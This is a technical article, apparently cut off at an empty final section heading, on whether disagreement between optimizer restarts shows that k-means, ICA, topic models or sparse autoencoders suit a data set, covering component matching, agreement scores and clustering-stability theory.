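# Disagreement between optimizer restarts as a test of whether a decomposition method applies

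## Decomposition methods, restarts and what it means for a method to apply

A decomposition method describes a data set by a set of learned components, such as groups of similar points, source signals, themes in a collection of documents, or directions inside a neural network. Most of these methods have no formula for the best description, so they start with a random guess and improve it step by step until an objective, a number that measures how well the description fits, stops improving. A restart is a new run on the same data with the same settings and a different random guess. Restarts often return different components. Researchers have taken this disagreement as a sign that the components are unreliable, and sometimes that the method does not suit the data at all. Whether the second conclusion is right depends on why the runs disagreed.

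### Four decomposition methods

K-means takes $n$ points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and a number of clusters $K$, which the analyst picks in advance. It looks for $K$ centres that make the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$Q(c_1, \dots, c_K) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k} \|X_i - c_k\|^2$$

The usual algorithm assigns every point to its closest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*). It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. A component is a cluster, which consists of a centre and the points nearest to it.

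Independent component analysis (ICA) separates signals that overlap in a set of recordings. *Icasso*, a paper by Himberg and Hyvärinen on software for checking ICA results, uses a two-minute recording from 122 magnetic sensors around a person's head. The sensors picked up brain activity along with heartbeat, eye movements, muscle activity and a digital watch. The model is $x = As$, where $x$ holds the recorded signals, $s$ the unknown sources, also called components, and $A$ the unknown proportions in which they mix. The algorithm searches for a matrix $W$ such that the entries of $s = Wx$ are statistically independent. Mixtures of independent signals tend to have distributions closer to a bell curve (a Gaussian) than the signals themselves do, so ICA programs commonly optimize a "contrast function" that measures departure from that shape.

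Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the best-known topic model. Its input is the count of each word in each document, so it ignores word order. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) define a topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary. They describe a random process that could generate a document by first drawing its mix of topics, then drawing a topic from that mix for each word and the word from that topic. Fitting the model infers the topics and mixes from the words. The topics are the components, and the analyst chooses how many there are before fitting.

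A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes apart the internal activity of another neural network. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, its activations, and single entries of that vector often respond to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

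$$z = \sigma(W_{enc} h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec} z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder computes $z$, a list of non-negative strengths, one per dictionary entry, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{dec}$, each weighted by its strength. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, often with an added penalty that keeps $z$ sparse. The TopK variant instead keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. A component is a feature, usually represented by its column of $W_{dec}$. Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, in their main experiment.

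### Local optima and trivial symmetries

Suppose an analyst runs k-means with $K = 2$ on four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high. The best solution, called the global optimum, pairs the two points on the left and the two on the right. Each point then lies 1 unit from its centre, so $Q = 1$. Pairing the top two and the bottom two gives $Q = 4$, but the algorithm cannot leave this arrangement, because every point is closest to its own centre and every centre is the mean of its points. This split is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than any nearby solution but is not the best overall. If the analyst picks two of the four points at random as starting centres, the algorithm ends in the top–bottom split one time in three.

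The other methods have the same weakness. According to Himberg and Hyvärinen, most ICA algorithms find only a local optimum and return different components when run several times. Hosseiny Marani and Baumer explain in *A Review of Stability in Topic Modeling* that finding a topic model's global optimum is often computationally intractable, so programs find a local one that depends on the random start. Some LDA programs use Gibbs sampling instead of optimization. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws the topic of one word given the topics of all the others, and in principle it should move among all the good solutions until the starting point no longer matters. But according to *Rapid mixing in unimodal landscapes and efficient simulated annealing for multimodal distributions* (2021), this takes exponentially long for LDA if there is more than one local maximum. In practice, two samplers can therefore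 stay near the solutions where they began.

Some differences between runs are trivial symmetries, though, which change how a solution is written but not what it represents. K-means may number the same group 1 in one run and 2 in the next. In LDA, swapping two topic labels throughout leaves the posterior (the probability distribution over solutions, given the data) unchanged, as *Transport along Local Annealing Paths* (2026) notes for a model with two topics. With ten topics there are 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. In ICA, doubling a source and halving its column in $A$, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the product $As$ unchanged. Any comparison of two runs has to undo these symmetries first, usually by matching each component with its closest counterpart.

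Which changes count as trivial depends on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering an SAE's features doesn't change its function, and that standard training fixes their scale by holding every decoder vector at length 1. Sign matters in an ordinary SAE because it cannot use negative strengths, so a direction and its opposite are different features, and one dictionary may contain both. But Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, treat two dictionaries as equivalent if their vectors match up to order and any non-zero scaling, which can be negative, so a feature and its opposite count as a match.

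Rotating the axes of a decomposition turns each component into a blend of several original ones, so an analyst who interprets components one by one will interpret different things, even if the rotated version fits just as well.

### Two conditions for a method to apply

A method applies to a data set if its answer is unique and correct. Unique means that the objective determines one answer for these data, up to trivial symmetries. Correct means that this answer reflects real structure, such as groups that exist in the population or signals that physical sources emitted.

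Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, draw nearly the same line for the representations that neural networks learn. They call a model statistically identifiable if any two of its best solutions $f$ and $f'$ satisfy

$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \epsilon$$

for some simple transformation $h$, such as a reordering, and a small tolerance $\epsilon$. They call it structurally identifiable if every best solution satisfies $\|h \circ f - u\| \le \epsilon$, where $u$ is the true quantity behind the data. Their definitions concern the limit of infinite data, while a restart uses the data at hand, but the distinction carries over.

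Restarts directly test only uniqueness. An analyst can compare two runs without knowing $u$, so the comparison cannot confirm that either run is close to $u$. But disagreement can show that at least one run is wrong. If two runs are a distance $D$ apart after the best reordering and sign flips, their distances from $u$ must add up to at least $D$ by the triangle inequality, so at least one run is $D/2$ or more from $u$. This is why Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth. Agreement does not limit how far the runs are from $u$, because two runs with $D = 0$ may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

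Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, give a very simple case of the shared mistake. They draw points from two groups, two thirds of them around 5 and one third around −5, and fit a single normal distribution with an unknown mean. The posterior has one peak, near 5/3, and any competent run will find it. This answer is unique but wrong, because it lies in the gap between the groups, where there are almost no data.

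Some uses of a decomposition don't require it to be correct. In a footnote to the LDA paper, Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words. An analyst who uses topics to compress documents can take the same position, but reporting that a newspaper covered six themes in a given year requires the decomposition to be correct.

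### Restarts and resampling

A restart holds the data fixed and changes the starting point. Resampling changes the data, for example by drawing a bootstrap sample, a data set of the same size picked at random with replacement from the original. Himberg and Hyvärinen built their ICA software to do either or both, because restarts help detect error that comes from the algorithm, while resampling helps detect error that comes from having collected one particular sample.

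Restarts of principal component analysis (PCA) can agree perfectly even when the method does not apply to the data. PCA finds the perpendicular axes along which a data set varies most, and it can compute them directly, with no random start. A Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction has no special axes. Any finite sample from it is still slightly longer in some direction because of sampling noise, and PCA returns that direction on every run. The longest direction changes from sample to sample. In two dimensions, the leading axes of two independent samples differ by 45 degrees on average, as two randomly drawn lines would.

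Conversely, an analyst who bootstraps the data but always starts the optimizer from the same point may reach the same local optimum each time and never learn that there are others.

For k-means, von Luxburg calls the two effects jittering, where new samples slightly shift the boundaries between clusters, and jumping, where new starting points lead the algorithm to a different local optimum. She suspects that jumping matters more in practice, because two different local optima usually differ more than two slightly shifted copies of the same one do. She also notes that people usually compute stability with random starts and different samples at once, so a published stability score often mixes both effects. SAE studies can separate the two effects, as Paulo and Belrose did by training their SAEs on the same data in the same order and varying only the initial weights. If a new seed also reshuffles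 the training data, the comparison is no longer a pure restart.

### Why restarts disagree

Disagreement has at least four possible causes, and they call for different responses.

Restarts may disagree because the optimizer is weak. In the rectangle example, k-means sometimes stops at $Q = 4$ even though a solution with $Q = 1$ exists, and the remedy is to keep the best of several runs or choose better starting points. This kind of disagreement is not evidence against the method, and it can occur even when the model is right. Yao and colleagues fitted a correct two-group model, with the group sizes known, to 30 points from the two groups described above, and four of their eight sampling runs got trapped in a solution that had the groups the wrong way round. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to an objective with many local optima, but this explanation leaves open whether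 some of those optima are clearly better than others.

There may also be several equally good solutions. If the rectangle is shrunk to a square with sides of 2 units, both splits score $Q = 1$. A better optimizer will not help, because there is no single best answer. Himberg and Hyvärinen describe the same situation in ICA, where the contrast function can have many equally good minima when real data depart from the model. They conclude that the components are then "simply not well-defined". Gerasimov and colleagues report something similar in SAEs, where features that fail to recur individually still span much the same subspace from run to run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

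Restarts can also disagree because the number of components is wrong. If k-means is run with three clusters on data with two well-separated groups, it will typically cut one group in half, and the starting centres determine which one. Using too few clusters can have the same effect. With four equal groups at the corners of a square and $K = 2$, a horizontal and a vertical split are equally reasonable.

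Finally, the model may not fit the data, whatever the number of components. K-means represents a cluster by its centre, so it can only split a long or curved cluster into compact pieces, and there may be no natural place for the cuts. ICA fails in a similar way on Gaussian sources. If two independent Gaussian signals have equal variance, every rotation of them is also a pair of independent Gaussian signals, so the data give no basis for choosing one pair over another. Yao and colleagues take a posterior with several peaks as a sign that no single setting of the model's parameters is likely to have produced the data. In one of their examples, they fit LDA with five topics to *Pride and Prejudice*. The top words in the topic of the novel's first paragraph included "wickham" and "lydia" in one run and "lady" and "catherine" in another. LDA assumes that words are drawn independently from the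 five topics, which is not how Austen wrote, so the model is certainly wrong to some degree. The example does not show how much of the disagreement comes from that and how much from samplers that got stuck.

The causes overlap, since a wrong number of clusters is a kind of misfit, and misfit often produces ties between solutions. Comparing the runs' objective values helps identify a weak optimizer. Large gaps suggest that some runs stopped too early, while runs with different components but nearly equal values suggest a tie. This comparison is less informative for SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that do not recur barely changes the reconstruction, so two SAEs can differ in many features and still reach almost the same objective value, even if one is the better solution.

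## Matching the components of two runs and scoring their agreement

Feature 7 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 7 in another, because the numbering depends on the random start. The same is true of clusters, sources and topics. An analyst comparing two runs therefore has to match their components before measuring how similar they are, and there are several reasonable ways to do each step.

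### One-to-one matching

Suppose two SAE runs, A and B, each found three features. The table gives the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

One-to-one matching gives each feature in run A a different partner in run B, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. Here the best matching is A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2, with a total of 2.09 and a mean of 0.70. Matching each feature in order to its best remaining partner would instead pair A2 with B2 and leave only B3 for A3, lowering the total to 1.97.

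Three features allow six matchings, so an analyst can check them all by hand. But $n$ features allow $n!$ matchings, which rules this out even for a few dozen. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without going through them all. It works with costs, so the analyst first turns each similarity into a cost, for example by subtracting it from 1. The algorithm then subtracts the smallest entry of each row from that row, and after that the smallest entry of each column from that column:

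$$
\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.90&0.95\\0.80&0.28&0.60\\0.85&0.26&0.70\end{pmatrix}
\to
\begin{pmatrix}0&0.85&0.90\\0.52&0&0.32\\0.59&0&0.44\end{pmatrix}
\to
\begin{pmatrix}0&0.85&0.58\\0.52&0&0\\0.59&0&0.12\end{pmatrix}
$$

Every matching uses one entry from each row and one from each column, so these subtractions lower the cost of all matchings by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. No entry is negative, so a matching whose entries are all zero must have the lowest cost. In the last matrix, the entries for A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2 are all zero. A larger matrix often has no such matching yet, and the algorithm then keeps shifting costs between rows and columns until one appears.

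The running time grows with the cube of the number of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report that comparing two dictionaries with 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

An SAE feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which can diverge during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on each set of vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7, a common cut-off in SAE studies.

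### Nearest-neighbour matching

A simpler rule matches each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B, even if that feature is already matched. In the example, A1 matches B1 at 0.95, while A2 and A3 both match B2, at 0.72 and 0.74. The mean is 0.80 and all three features reach 0.7. Under one-to-one matching, the mean was 0.70 and only two features reached 0.7. The whole difference comes from A2, which one-to-one matching pairs with B3 at 0.40 because B2 is matched with A3.

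Nearest-neighbour matching is enough to check whether run B contains anything like A2. One-to-one matching is better for checking whether the two dictionaries are the same up to reordering, because it does not match B2 to both A2 and A3. Those two features could be near-copies of each other, but their cosines with B2 correspond to angles of about 44 and 42 degrees, so they could also be as much as 86 degrees apart. Nearest-neighbour matching can therefore count two almost perpendicular features as recurring because both match the same feature in run B.

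The result also depends on which run comes first. Starting from run B, the nearest neighbours of B1, B2 and B3 are A1 (0.95), A3 (0.74) and A2 (0.40), which gives a mean of 0.70 and two matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages the two directions, which here would give 0.75. Keeping only mutual best matches, where each feature is the other's nearest neighbour, leaves A1–B1 and A3–B2, with a mean of 0.85. This score is the highest only because the rule drops A2 and B3 from the average.

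In two large SAE studies, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching made little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched under the two rules had an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one). Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features barely changed, and that most features had the same similarity under both rules. The exceptions were features like A2, whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another feature. Such conflicts were evidently rare in these dictionaries, but they should be more common when one dictionary is larger than the other or contains many near-duplicates, so the result may not carry over.

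Gerasimov and colleagues preferred nearest neighbours because the rule takes much less computation, which matters when looking up every feature in 95 other runs. It also lets them calculate a recurrence rate for each feature.

### Scores for clusters and features

Most scores for clusterings look at which points end up together and ignore where the centres are. Let $s_i$ be the label that one run gives to the $i$-th of $n$ points, and $t_i$ the label from the other run. The minimal matching distance, which von Luxburg considers the most convenient choice for theoretical work, is the share of points on which the runs disagree under the best possible relabelling:

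$$d_{MM} = \min_{\pi} \frac{\left|\{\, i : s_i \neq \pi(t_i) \,\}\right|}{n}$$

The numerator counts the points whose labels differ, and $\pi$ runs over all ways of renumbering the $K$ clusters. The Hungarian algorithm can find the best renumbering, using the number of points two clusters share as their similarity.

One k-means run can split the four corners of a rectangle into left and right pairs while another splits them into top and bottom pairs. Two of the four points then have different labels however the clusters are numbered, so the distance is 0.5. This is the largest possible distance when $K = 2$, because if more than half the points disagreed, swapping the labels in one run would bring the number below half. When $K = 10$, the distance can exceed 0.5, so the same value no longer means complete disagreement.

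Other scores compare pairs of points instead of matching components. The Rand index is the share of pairs that both runs put together or both runs keep apart. The rectangle has six pairs, and the two splits agree only on the two diagonal pairs, which they both separate, so the index is 1/3.

For SAEs, Song and colleagues use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which they take from research on ICA. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with feature vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

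$$\mathrm{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j \rangle|}{\|a_i\| \, \|b_j\|}$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary and $M$ runs over all one-to-one matchings of $n$ pairs. Each term is a cosine similarity without its sign. Dividing by the lengths removes differences of scale, and the maximum over matchings removes differences of order. The pairwise version, PW-MCC, applies the formula to two learned dictionaries of equal size, and with more than two runs it is the average over all pairs of runs. In the example with three features it is 0.70. On synthetic data, where the true dictionary is available, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the true one and so measure recovery.

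If the dictionaries differ in size, the surplus features don't count toward the score. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data that had 80 true ones. The MCC with the true dictionary was 0.95, while the PW-MCC between runs was 0.77. They attribute the gap to ambiguity, since several learned features can match one true feature about equally well, and different runs settle on different ones. But the definition of the score also contributes to the gap, because the comparison with the truth counts only the best 80 pairs, while PW-MCC includes all 160 features.

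MCC gives one score for a whole dictionary, but ICA researchers often want a score for each component. Himberg and Hyvärinen's software provides these scores by clustering the components from many runs and measuring how compact and isolated each cluster is.

### Scores for topics

People usually interpret a topic by reading only its most probable words. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compares topics in three ways, two of which use only each topic's ten most probable words.

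The Jaccard index divides the number of words in both lists by the number in either:

$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

If two top-ten lists share eight words, they contain twelve different words in total, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. In both cases the index is lower than the fraction of each list that is shared, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

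The Jaccard index ignores the order of the words. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the lists. At each depth $d$, it calculates the agreement $A_d$, which is the number of words that the first $d$ places of both lists share, divided by $d$. It then takes a weighted sum, with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{10} p^{d-1} A_d + p^{10} A_{10}$$

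The last term covers the words below tenth place, assuming that agreement stays at $A_{10}$. Magsarjav and colleagues set $p = 0.9$. If two lists differ only in the order of their first two words, $A_1$ is 0 and every other $A_d$ is 1, so the score is 0.90. Swapping the ninth and tenth words instead gives 0.995. The Jaccard index is 1 in both cases.

Jensen–Shannon similarity uses the full distributions. For topics $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

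$$JSS(P, Q) = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q\|M)}$$

where $D_{KL}(P\|M) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$ measures how far $P$ is from $M$. It is 1 for identical topics and 0 for topics with no words in common. Suppose the vocabulary has just two words, and one run gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. The word lists are identical, so both list-based scores are 1, but the Jensen–Shannon similarity is only 0.70. An analyst who only reads the top words to name a topic may not care about this difference. It matters more if the probabilities go into a later calculation, such as estimating how much of each document is about a topic.

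Any of these scores can fill the table that the Hungarian algorithm needs. In *Topic Model Stability for Hierarchical Summarization*, Miller and McCoy (2017) multiply the cosine between two topics' word counts by how common the topics are, so that matching common topics takes priority. They treat any cosine of 0.25 or less as zero, so a topic can end up without a partner. Plain one-to-one matching between models of equal size would pair it with whichever topic was left over.

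### Average similarity and the share of matched components

Once the pairs are fixed, an analyst can report their average similarity or the share that exceeds a cut-off. The two can give very different impressions. If ten features all match at 0.69, the mean is 0.69 and none exceeds a cut-off of 0.7. If five match at 1.0 and five at 0.38, the mean is the same, but half the features exceed the cut-off.

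Real SAEs look more like the second case. Paulo and Belrose found two peaks in the matched similarities, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs. The average similarity was 0.72 for features where the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner, and 0.33 where they gave different ones. An overall mean falls between the peaks, so it describes few features. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They list matched similarities by range for one pair of runs, in which 2,743 of 16,383 feature pairs (17%) were below 0.58.

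Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with three seeds per setting, and scored the same SAEs in three ways. The "paired" column is the share of features with a decoder neighbour above 0.7, and "strictly shared" is the share that passes Paulo and Belrose's test on both encoder and decoder. In the tied settings, each decoder starts as a copy of the encoder. The penalty discourages large weights.

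| Setting | Mean maximum cosine | Paired | Strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied, L2 penalty | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied, L2 penalty | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

The first two settings have nearly the same mean, but the paired share is more than six times as high in the first. The penalty lowers the mean and the paired share for tied SAEs but raises the strictly shared fraction sevenfold, so whether it makes them more reproducible depends on the measure. The strict test is far harder to pass than the decoder test alone. In the first row, almost half the features have a close decoder neighbour, but fewer than one in fifty also have a unique partner whose encoder matches.

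The scores also depend on which features are counted. The L2 penalty leaves many features dead, with weights close to zero, and including them lowers the scores. For the tied SAEs, the strictly shared fraction is 12.5% over all features and 22.5% over live ones. In a separate experiment on a language model, Jedryszek and Crook computed both the mean and the strict share over live features only, and the penalty raised both.

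Weighting also affects agreement scores for topic models. Miller and McCoy report both the proportion of topics that were matched and a similarity that weights each pair by the topics' share of the corpus. Suppose two runs have ten topics each, and nine pairs match with a cosine of 0.9, but the unmatched topic in each run accounts for half the words in the corpus. The proportion matched is 0.9, while the weighted similarity is 0.45.

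A mean maximum cosine is also hard to interpret without a null baseline, because even a random vector has a fairly close neighbour in a large dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports a value of 0.73 for SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. This is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, which is therefore about 0.30.

### Direction, activation and effect

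Comparing decoder vectors is convenient because it requires only the weights, but it ignores the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which studies features across layers, points out that a high cosine between two features' decoder vectors does not show that the features are active on the same tokens (words or pieces of words).

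Matching features by decoder direction can give a much higher score than matching them by activation pattern. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) matches the features of a 2,048-feature SAE between successive checkpoints of its training on Pythia-160M. The average cosine between matched decoder vectors never fell below 0.984. When features were matched by their activations over a fixed set of inputs, the similarity started at 0.13 and only later rose to 1.0. The features were changing what they responded to while their directions hardly moved. These checkpoints come from a single run, and their shared starting point keeps the directions closer than they would be between restarts. But *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar lag between seeds. Longer training raised decoder agreement, while agreement in activations and function trailed behind.

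To match by activation, an analyst runs both SAEs on the same text, records how strongly each feature responds to each token, and pairs features whose responses correlate. *SharedSAE* (2026) did this for two SAEs trained on a Qwen3 language model with different seeds. The correlation was 0.770 when every feature was paired with its best match and 0.871 when only mutual best matches counted, but these figures come from a single pair of runs. Topic researchers face the same choice. Miller and McCoy match topics by their words, and they describe earlier work in which de Waal and Barnard matched topics by the documents in which they appear.

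Matching directions is still a useful shortcut. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature in matched pairs and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs below about 0.11. The test covered only 20 pairs in each range, and similar explanations do not guarantee that the features do the same thing in the model.

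Testing whether a learned feature has a causal effect requires an intervention, such as removing the feature and measuring how the output changes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) did this in a toy model and found that some learned features had no causal effect even though they matched a true feature with a cosine of almost exactly 1. The share of matched features without an effect was 9% in a very good SAE and as high as 77% in a degraded one.

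Activation matching has a weakness of its own, because two features can respond to the same kind of thing without responding to the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, address this by representing a feature as a distribution over the model's activation vectors. They take the tokens on which the feature is strongest and give each one a weight proportional to the feature's strength there, so that the weights sum to 1. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is then the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other:

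$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, C_{pq}$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from token $p$ of feature $i$ to token $q$ of feature $j$, and $C_{pq}$ is the cost of moving it, which depends on how far apart the model's activations on the two tokens are. A feature that is strongest on "Paris" and "London" and one that is strongest on "Rome" and "Berlin" share no tokens, but the distance between them can still be small if the model represents the four cities similarly. Multiplying all of a feature's strengths by a constant leaves its weights unchanged, so differences of scale don't affect the distance.

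Cao and colleagues developed the method for matching features between layers of one model, where they found it more accurate than comparing decoder vectors, but they did not test it on restarts. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that compares cosine and optimal-transport matching across seeds. The benchmark tests whether removing either feature in a matched pair has a similar effect and whether one can substitute for the other.

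## What restart disagreement reveals in clustering

Analysts who use k-means rarely know the right number of clusters $K$. They cannot choose it by minimizing the loss $Q$, because extra centres always allow a lower loss, down to zero when every point has its own. Many instead try several values of $K$ and keep the one whose clusterings change least from run to run. In the theory of this rule, agreement between runs depends only partly on whether $K$ is right.

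### Choosing K by stability

von Luxburg describes the usual procedure. For each candidate $K$, the analyst makes $b$ perturbed copies of the data, clusters each copy into $K$ groups and averages the distances between the resulting clusterings $C_1, \dots, C_b$:

$$\text{Instab}(K) = \frac{1}{b^2} \sum_{i,j=1}^{b} d(C_i, C_j)$$

Here $d$ can be the minimal matching distance, the share of points on which two clusterings differ after the best relabelling. The analyst then picks the $K$ with the lowest instability. Perturbing the data can mean drawing a random subsample, adding noise to the points or projecting them onto a few random dimensions. A perturbation that is too strong destroys the groups, while one that is too weak makes every $K$ look stable. Instability also tends to rise with $K$ even in data without clusters, so many versions of the rule divide instability by a null baseline before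 comparing values of $K$.

The usual motivating example has four equal groups at the corners of a square. With $K = 2$, two splits tie. With $K = 5$, different samples lead the algorithm to cut different groups, and only $K = 4$ gives the same answer every time. However, the example depends on the square's symmetry.

### Stability with a perfect optimizer

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves that instability goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever the value of $K$, if the optimizer always finds the global optimum and the objective has a single global minimum on the whole population.

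The proof is short. Let $C^*$ be the best clustering of the population. Because it is the only best one, any clustering with nearly the same loss must also be nearly the same clustering. More exactly, for every distance $\eta$ there is a margin $\varepsilon$ such that a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum implies a distance below $\eta$ from $C^*$. On a large enough sample, the optimizer's solution has a population loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, except with some small probability $\delta$. Distances never exceed 1, so the solution's expected distance from $C^*$ is at most $\eta + \delta$. For the solutions $C_1$ and $C_2$ from two independent samples, the triangle inequality then gives

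$$E\,d(C_1, C_2) \le E\,d(C_1, C^*) + E\,d(C^*, C_2) \le 2(\eta + \delta)$$

Both $\eta$ and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes if the sample is large enough. The argument does not depend on how many groups the population has.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If a symmetry of the data, such as a mirror reflection, turns each best clustering into a different one with the same loss, then some samples lead to one and some to the other, and the instability never disappears. They conjectured that any tie between different best clusterings has this effect. Simon's lecture slides, *Stability of Clustering* (2007), credit *Stability of K-Means Clustering* (Ben-David, Pál and Simon, 2007) with showing that k-means is stable exactly when the best clustering is unique.

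In an example from von Luxburg, three equal round groups are centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. With $K = 2$, the algorithm has to merge two of them. Merging the top two, which are 10 units apart, gives a loss of about 19, while merging the left two, which are 14 units apart, gives about 35. A perfect optimizer merges the top two on any reasonably large sample, so $K = 2$ is stable even though there are three groups.

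Even data without groups can pass the test. Ben-David and colleagues consider points spread evenly between 0 and 1. For every $K$, the unique best solution cuts the interval into $K$ equal pieces, so every $K$ is stable.

In another of their examples, a small change in the data makes an unstable $K$ stable. Half the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half evenly between 12 and 16. With $K = 3$ there are two best solutions, one with centres at 2, 13 and 15 and the other with centres at 1, 3 and 14. Both have a loss of 0.833, so $K = 3$ is unstable. If the left interval instead holds 49% of the points and the right one 51%, splitting the right interval gives a loss of 0.823 and splitting the left gives 0.843. $K = 3$ then becomes stable in the limit, although three is no better an answer for these groups than before. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, Ben-David and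 colleagues conclude that stability is poorly suited to choosing $K$.

Reaching that limit can take a lot of data, however. With the 49–51 split, a sample needs about 23,000 points before it favours the better solution 98% of the time. At a few hundred points, $K = 3$ would still look unstable. Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006), in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, showed that when solutions are tied, replacing far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ points leaves the clustering nearly unchanged, while replacing a number proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ can switch it to another optimum. In a sample of a million, $\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1% of the points. An analyst who replaces far fewer points than that would see stability even at an exact tie.

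### Rescaled instability

Shamir and Tishby (2010), in *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering*, defend the rule for large samples. Instability may go to zero for every $K$, but it does not go to zero equally fast. They multiply it by $\sqrt{n}$ and show that the result settles at a value that depends on $K$. In von Luxburg's account, this value is

$$\text{RInstab}(K) = \sum_{i<j} \int_{B_{ij}} \frac{V_{ij}}{\|c_i - c_j\|}\, p(x)\, dx$$

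where $B_{ij}$ is the boundary between clusters $i$ and $j$, $p(x)$ is the density of the data there, and $V_{ij}$ describes how much the boundary fluctuates between samples. The formula measures the amount of jittering, because points change cluster when a shifting boundary passes over them. A boundary through a crowded region passes over many points, and one through an empty gap passes over none.

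In the two-interval example with the 49–51 split, $K = 2$ puts its boundary in the empty gap, so its instability is zero. $K = 3$ puts an extra boundary at 14, in the middle of the right interval, and its instability is about $0.23/\sqrt{n}$. With a million points per sample, the clusterings from two samples would disagree on about 0.023% of points. Both values of $K$ therefore look stable on the plain score, but multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$ gives scores of 0 and about 0.23.

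*Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries* (Ben-David and von Luxburg, 2008) expresses the same idea as an upper bound, showing that instability can be large only if many points lie close to the boundaries. The paper also gives counterexamples to the converse, in which sampling noise moves the centres parallel to a boundary. The boundary then stays in place, so the clustering is stable even though the boundary cuts through a dense region. Von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects that, in practice, a perfect optimizer would usually be unstable when $K$ is too large and stable when $K$ is right or too small.

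This defence does not apply to restarts. Jittering comes from new samples, so a perfect optimizer restarted on the same data would show none. Restarts could therefore reveal a wrong $K$ only through the optimizer's imperfections.

### Random starts and too many clusters

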